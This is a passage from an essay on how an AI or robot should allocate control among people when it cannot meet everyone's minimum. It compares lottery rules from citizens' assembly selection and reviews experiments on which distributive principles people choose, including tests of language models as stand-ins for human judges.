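Minimax makes the highest chance of selection as low as possible. This limits what a volunteer can gain by lying, but it does not protect the volunteers with the lowest chances. In eight of the nine real assemblies that Baharav and Flanigan analysed, it left at least one volunteer with practically no chance of a place.

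Their compromise, called Goldilocks, chooses the lottery that minimizes

highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance

In seven of the nine assemblies, Goldilocks came within 10 percent of the best possible values for both the lowest and highest chances of selection. In another, leximin's highest chance was 3.5 times the best possible value and Goldilocks's was about 1.4 times, but Goldilocks's lowest chance was only 70 percent of leximin's. In four of the assemblies, no rule could reduce the highest chance because the quotas guaranteed someone a place under every lottery.

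Volunteers can still gain by lying under Goldilocks, as the example shows, but a larger pool offers more protection. Baharav and Flanigan prove that, if every type of volunteer is common enough and a fixed share of the pool may lie, a liar's maximum gain shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the pool's size. Under leximin, it may not shrink at all. They do not measure how often people lie, but organizers told them that it happens, usually when people claim to belong to underrepresented groups whose membership is hard to check.

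In *Maximally Random Sortition*, De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) give up equal chances as the main goal and use the maximum-entropy rule in the table, which chooses every valid panel with the same probability. Drawing ten names at random and starting again until a panel meets the quotas would give the same result, but their algorithm is much faster. It produced a panel in 78 of 86 real cases. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the rule's resistance to manipulation is as good as possible in large pools.

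Maximum entropy protects the worst off less than leximin or Goldilocks does. Across 47 real cases, the lowest chance averaged 3.4 percent under maximum entropy, 8.0 percent under leximin and 7.7 percent under Goldilocks. Where people can misreport, Goldilocks therefore looks like a better alternative to leximin than maximum entropy for a designer who wants to protect the worst off.

De Azevedo and Gölz also offer a version that aims for leximin's chances but spreads them over as many panels as possible, because lotteries with the same individual chances can still differ in who gets chosen together. This would matter for control too. Suppose a robot can meet the floors of only two out of four patients, and patients 1 and 2 are a couple who can help each other. The robot could toss a coin to choose between the couple and the other two patients, or it could pick any two patients at random. Leximin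 ranks these lotteries equally because both give everyone a 50 percent chance, but the coin toss leaves both members of the couple below their floors half the time, while the random pick does so only one time in six.

### What a lottery does for the loser

A lottery spreads the risk of falling below a floor, but the loser still falls below it, as in the coin toss over the trolley. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* follows the philosopher John Broome in judging an allocation by the chances people had beforehand. On the opposing view, only the result counts. A control floor fits that view because it concerns what a person can actually do.

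That leaves lotteries the smaller role of deciding who bears an unavoidable shortfall. This is easiest to defend when everyone's claim is equally strong. As the same paper points out, a lottery also expresses how the decision-maker regards people's claims, so someone with a stronger claim may object to getting only an equal chance.

Losing may also do more harm when control is at stake. A volunteer who isn't picked for an assembly carries on much as before, while a patient who loses the coin toss may be unable to leave the room. A charter school without classrooms is a closer comparison, but its loss is all or nothing, whereas a loss of control is usually partial.

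Leximin over chances doesn't account for this difference. Suppose two people have floors of 3 bits, and a robot can either give both of them 2.9 bits or toss a coin between (3, 0) and (0, 3). Leximin over chances selects the coin toss because the first plan gives neither person any chance of reaching 3 bits. But the coin toss always leaves one of them with no control. Leximin over amounts, applied to the result, selects (2.9, 2.9).

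The same thing happens in the three-plan example, where plan C gives (1.9, 6, 6). Only the plan (3, 0, 0) meets person 1's floor, and all four fallback rules reject it. But using C half the time and (3, 0, 0) the other half gives everyone a 50 percent chance of meeting their floor, and no lottery raises the lowest chance above that. Leximin over chances therefore requires the robot to leave two people with no control half the time.

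The lower floor of 1 bit suggested earlier for the headcount rule would also prevent this. It would work like an assembly's quotas, which every panel in the lottery must meet before leximin equalizes any chances. The floor would exclude (3, 0, 0), so the robot would always choose C and person 1 would have no chance of reaching 3 bits, like a volunteer who fits on no valid panel.

How often the robot repeats the draw also matters. If it tosses a coin every week, a patient has a 1 in 16 chance of losing all of the next four weeks. Taking turns gives each patient the same share of good weeks and never two bad weeks in a row. A lottery is therefore more useful for decisions that a robot cannot easily reverse, such as which of two homes gets the only wheelchair ramp.

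## Studies of people: which fallback they choose

A fallback rule is easier to defend if the people who live under it would have chosen it. No published study has examined which rule people want an AI to follow when it cannot meet everyone's control floor. Researchers have instead asked people how to divide income, drinks, harvests and the benefits of health policies. Almost nobody chose maximin when they could choose a guaranteed minimum, but many put the worst-off person first when they didn't have that option.

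### Groups that could choose a floor

In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) set up a laboratory version of Rawls's veil of ignorance. They asked groups of five students in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw to agree on a rule for dividing income. In most versions, each member then received an income at random.

The instructions described four rules, and groups could also propose their own. Most groups first practised on tables like the one below, where each rule leads to a different distribution.

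| Rule | Lowest income | Average income | Highest income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | $13,000 | $14,800 | $17,000 |
| Highest average with a floor of $12,000 | $12,500 | $19,200 | $30,000 |
| Highest average with a gap of at most $15,000 | $11,000 | $20,900 | $26,000 |
| Highest average | $8,000 | $23,550 | $40,000 |

Compared with the floor rule, maximin raises the lowest income by $500 and lowers the average by $4,400. Of the 88 groups, 81 reached a decision:

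| Rule chosen | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average above a floor | 63 | 78% |
| Highest average | 10 | 12% |
| Highest average with a limited gap | 7 | 9% |
| Maximin | 1 | 1% |

The seven groups that failed to agree were all in Warsaw, where the experimenters had mistakenly cut discussion off after five minutes.

The members' private rankings followed the same pattern as the group choices, which the need to agree could have pushed towards a middle option. On a scale from 0 (ranked last) to 30 (ranked first), the floor rule averaged 26 after the vote. Maximin averaged 7.5, the lowest of the four.

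The stakes were small, since the practice rounds paid $1 for every $10,000 of income. To make people worry more about the lowest incomes, Frohlich and Oppenheimer gave some groups tables with lower minimums and higher maximums. They gave other groups a $40 credit, and the rule each group chose determined how much each person lost from it. None of the 30 groups in these versions chose maximin.

The result also held in Poland, where a local team ran the experiment and nine of the 12 groups that reached agreement chose a floor. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) cites a later experiment by Bruner in which people likewise preferred the highest total to maximin.

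The students' discussions help explain their choices. Many wanted nobody to go without food or housing, but worried that a high floor would weaken the incentive to work. One student was drawn to maximin at first, then asked why anyone should work hard and hand over the money. The worry about destitution also applies to control and supports having floors, but the worry about incentives mostly doesn't apply, because a patient does not earn control over a door by working for it.

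### A floor that might be out of reach

The groups did not know which floors would be possible, so Frohlich and Oppenheimer needed a rule for when a group set its floor too high. In the basic version, the group would get the distribution whose lowest income was highest. In the table above, a floor of $14,000 would lead to the maximin distribution.

This is the closest parallel in these studies to a fallback for floors that cannot be met. In another version, members earned their income by correcting spelling mistakes, and an unattainable floor was replaced with 80 percent of the average. Frohlich and Oppenheimer implemented maximin the same way in that version, so groups that chose a floor also accepted maximin as its fallback, though they never voted on the fallback separately.

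Most North American groups also had little reason to think about the fallback, because their floors averaged about $11,000 and every practice table had at least one distribution with a lowest income of $13,000 or more. The median floor in Warsaw was $21,600, so if the Polish students saw similar tables, many asked for a minimum that no distribution could provide.

Groups could ensure that their floor can always be met by setting it a fixed amount below the highest attainable minimum, which amounts to maximin with a tolerance. But 61 of the 63 groups named a dollar figure, and the other two tied their floor to the average income. People may find a fixed minimum easier to understand or more reassuring.

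### Choices without a floor

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,508 people in Britain for the five online studies in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees in fields of unequal quality, and chose one of two principles for an AI assistant. Under one principle, the assistant helped the players who were most disadvantaged at the start. Under the other, it collected as many trees as possible by helping players with the densest fields. Some participants chose before they knew which field was theirs, and the rest chose afterwards.

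*How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), a summary of the research, reports that almost 75 percent of people behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged. The share was much lower among people who knew their field. The veil multiplied the odds of this choice by 9.3 in the first study, by 2.6 and 2.2 in the two largest, and by 4.5 in the fourth, even though participants there knew that the other players were bots.

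In the fifth study, participants saw bar charts of the results, but the principles were labeled only "Principle A" and "Principle B". The veil then had no significant effect. The wording will therefore probably matter when a designer asks people to choose a fallback rule.

The winning principle directs help to people who start behind, whatever the final result, so it is not quite maximin. Harsanyi's case of the two patients with pneumonia depended on the same difference.

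*How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once* (Gates, Griffiths and Dragan, 2020) asked people to choose for others. Participants imagined a hotel manager serving one drink to two guests and answered 20 questions, each with four drinks. In one question, the first drink was worth 3 points to one guest and 4 to the other, and the remaining drinks were worth 5 and 8, 4 and 11, and 2 and 12. A participant following maximin would pick the second drink, one maximizing the total would pick the third, and one minimizing inequality would pick the first.

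Gates and colleagues scored each rule by how much better it matched people's choices than random choices would. With a human manager, maximin scored 19.7, maximizing the total scored 11.2 and inequality aversion scored 10.9. With a robot manager, the scores were 16.7, 10.7 and 8.6. These rules often favour the same drink, so the researchers also fitted a model that assigned each rule a weight. When they pooled everyone's choices, maximin received all the weight, whether the manager was a human or a robot and whether the guests were friends or strangers.

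The result changed when participants imagined that they were one of the guests but did not know which. The model's weights were then 0.52 for maximin and 0.48 for the highest total. Each version had only 33 to 36 participants, so the exact split is uncertain.

In four of the 20 questions, the worse-off guest got the same amount from every drink, so these questions could have distinguished maximin from leximin. But Gates and colleagues did not test leximin as a separate rule or report the choices for each question.

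### The best compromise

Moore and colleagues compared the sum of everyone's benefits with the Nash product, which multiplies them. They asked American adults which of three health proposals was the best compromise between three groups of equal size. For example, one proposal might cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for the other two, while another cuts it by $51 for all three. The first has the higher sum (203 to 153), but the second has the higher product (132,651 to 10,201).

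When the two rules favoured different proposals, 54 percent of answers matched the product rule and 17 percent matched the sum rule. With charts to help people compare the proposals, the product rule's share rose to between 67 and 76 percent. The charts helped because people struggled with the numbers alone. Even when both rules favoured the same proposal, people without charts picked it only 42 percent of the time, while guessing would have given 33 percent.

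Moore and colleagues conclude that people prefer the product to both the sum and maximin. But their main set of scenarios cannot distinguish the product from leximin. Every benefit in that set is 1, 51 or 101, and with these values the two rules rank all proposals in the same order. Raising the lowest benefit from 1 to 51 multiplies the product by 51, while lowering the other two from 101 to 51 divides it by less than 4.

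In this set, plain maximin can differ from the product only where maximin leaves a tie. The product and leximin can favour different options in a second set of scenarios, where benefits range from 1 to 101. They also differ on the drinks question above, where the product favours 4 and 11 over 5 and 8 (44 against 40) and leximin favours 5 and 8. Gates and colleagues did not include the product among their rules.

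### Language models as stand-ins

Moore and colleagues also gave their scenarios to language models. GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But when the sum and the product agreed, it did no better than guessing in three of the four versions of the main set. These results come from a model that is now long out of date.

Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of AI agents. Like the students in the original experiment, the agents favoured maximising average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, but they agreed on this much more uniformly. Their judgements also depended on the underlying model and on the language of each agent's persona description.

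Models match people less well in other tests. In *General Social Agents* (2025), people were divided in most of the simple choices between two ways of splitting money, while AI agents without extra instructions strongly favoured the same side nearly every time. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares twelve models with people in standard economic games. One model matched people's average offer when the other player could refuse it, and none matched what people gave when the other player had no say.

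A designer therefore cannot poll models to learn which fallback people would accept. The uniformity that Deck and colleagues found could make a contested rule look widely accepted.

### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the options participants were given. Someone who wants a floor but cannot choose one may pick the rule that comes closest. In the drinks question, a person who wants both guests to get at least 5 points, and the highest total after that, picks the same drink as someone following maximin. If offered only two principles for an AI assistant, such a person might choose the one that helps the disadvantaged. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing mixed principles for this reason, since earlier experiments had found support for them.

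People's own position also affects what they choose. *Biases in choices about fairness* points out that behind a veil of ignorance, a statement about inequality becomes a statement about risk. Its example is a society where 2 percent of people live in poverty, which becomes a 2 percent chance of being poor. This may explain why Gates and colleagues' participants moved towards the highest total when they imagined receiving a drink themselves.

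Weidinger and colleagues found that the veil made people favour the worst-off more, compared with participants who knew their own field and could choose whatever benefited them. The drinks study instead compared people behind a veil with outsiders who had nothing to gain. The two results are consistent if people behind a veil favour the worst-off more than self-interested people do, but less than outsiders do.

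People's attitude to risk probably does not fully explain their choices behind the veil. In Weidinger and colleagues' first study, it explained 6.5 percent of the variation in those choices, while whether people mentioned fairness explained 51 percent. However, participants gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons.

None of the studies could reproduce the stakes Rawls had in mind. The harvesting game paid a bonus of at most £1.50, and the drinks were imaginary. People who accept some risk of a bad drink might refuse any risk of being unable to leave their room.

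The studies also differed in how much it cost others to help the worst-off. In the example from the health study, the worst-off group gains $50 while the other two lose $50 each. In the income table, the worst-off class gains $500 while the average falls by $4,400. This tradeoff is closer to the choice between plans B and C. Maximin did worst in the study where helping the worst-off cost the most, but that study also differed from the others in many other ways.

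### From income and drinks to control

None of these goods was control over one's own situation. The Tetris experiment by Claure and colleagues comes closest, but its participants played under a guarantee and did not choose a rule.

Gates and colleagues also let participants serve the same guests two or three drinks in a row. Participants then applied maximin to each guest's total, so they could accept a bad drink for one guest if a later drink made up for it. This result looks especially unsafe to transfer to control, because someone can have a good total and still spend hours without any control, as with taking turns on the ward.

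A direct test would describe plans such as A, B and C by what each person could and could not do, and state that no plan meets every floor. It would also offer the headcount and total-shortfall rules, which none of these studies did.

### Acceptance and correctness

Frohlich and Oppenheimer believe that agreement among impartial people is evidence of what is fair. They checked that the students were impartial by testing whether background explained the students' preferences. It explained only about 3 percent of the variation in initial support for the floor rule.

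Even a perfectly impartial group could be wrong. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, observes that a discriminatory policy can be popular without being just, and treats human preferences as evidence about how AI should behave, not as the final standard. Weidinger and colleagues also say that their results cannot settle a normative question.

We can learn more from such studies about legitimacy, which depends partly on whether people still accept a rule when it works against them. In their second study, Weidinger and colleagues asked participants to imagine another round in a new field. Some had chosen to help the disadvantaged and had benefited, but would now do better under the other principle. Of these, 66 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their field. Among people who had chosen the largest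 harvest, 29 percent kept their principle with the veil and 33 percent without it.

This is a reason to let people choose a fallback before they know whom it will favour. But a vote among students or online workers doesn't mean that a hospital's patients have consented, especially those with very little control. The patients themselves could also agree on a bad rule. If a ward voted unanimously for the headcount rule and the robot then chose (0, 3, 3), the first patient would be left with no control despite having voted for the rule.
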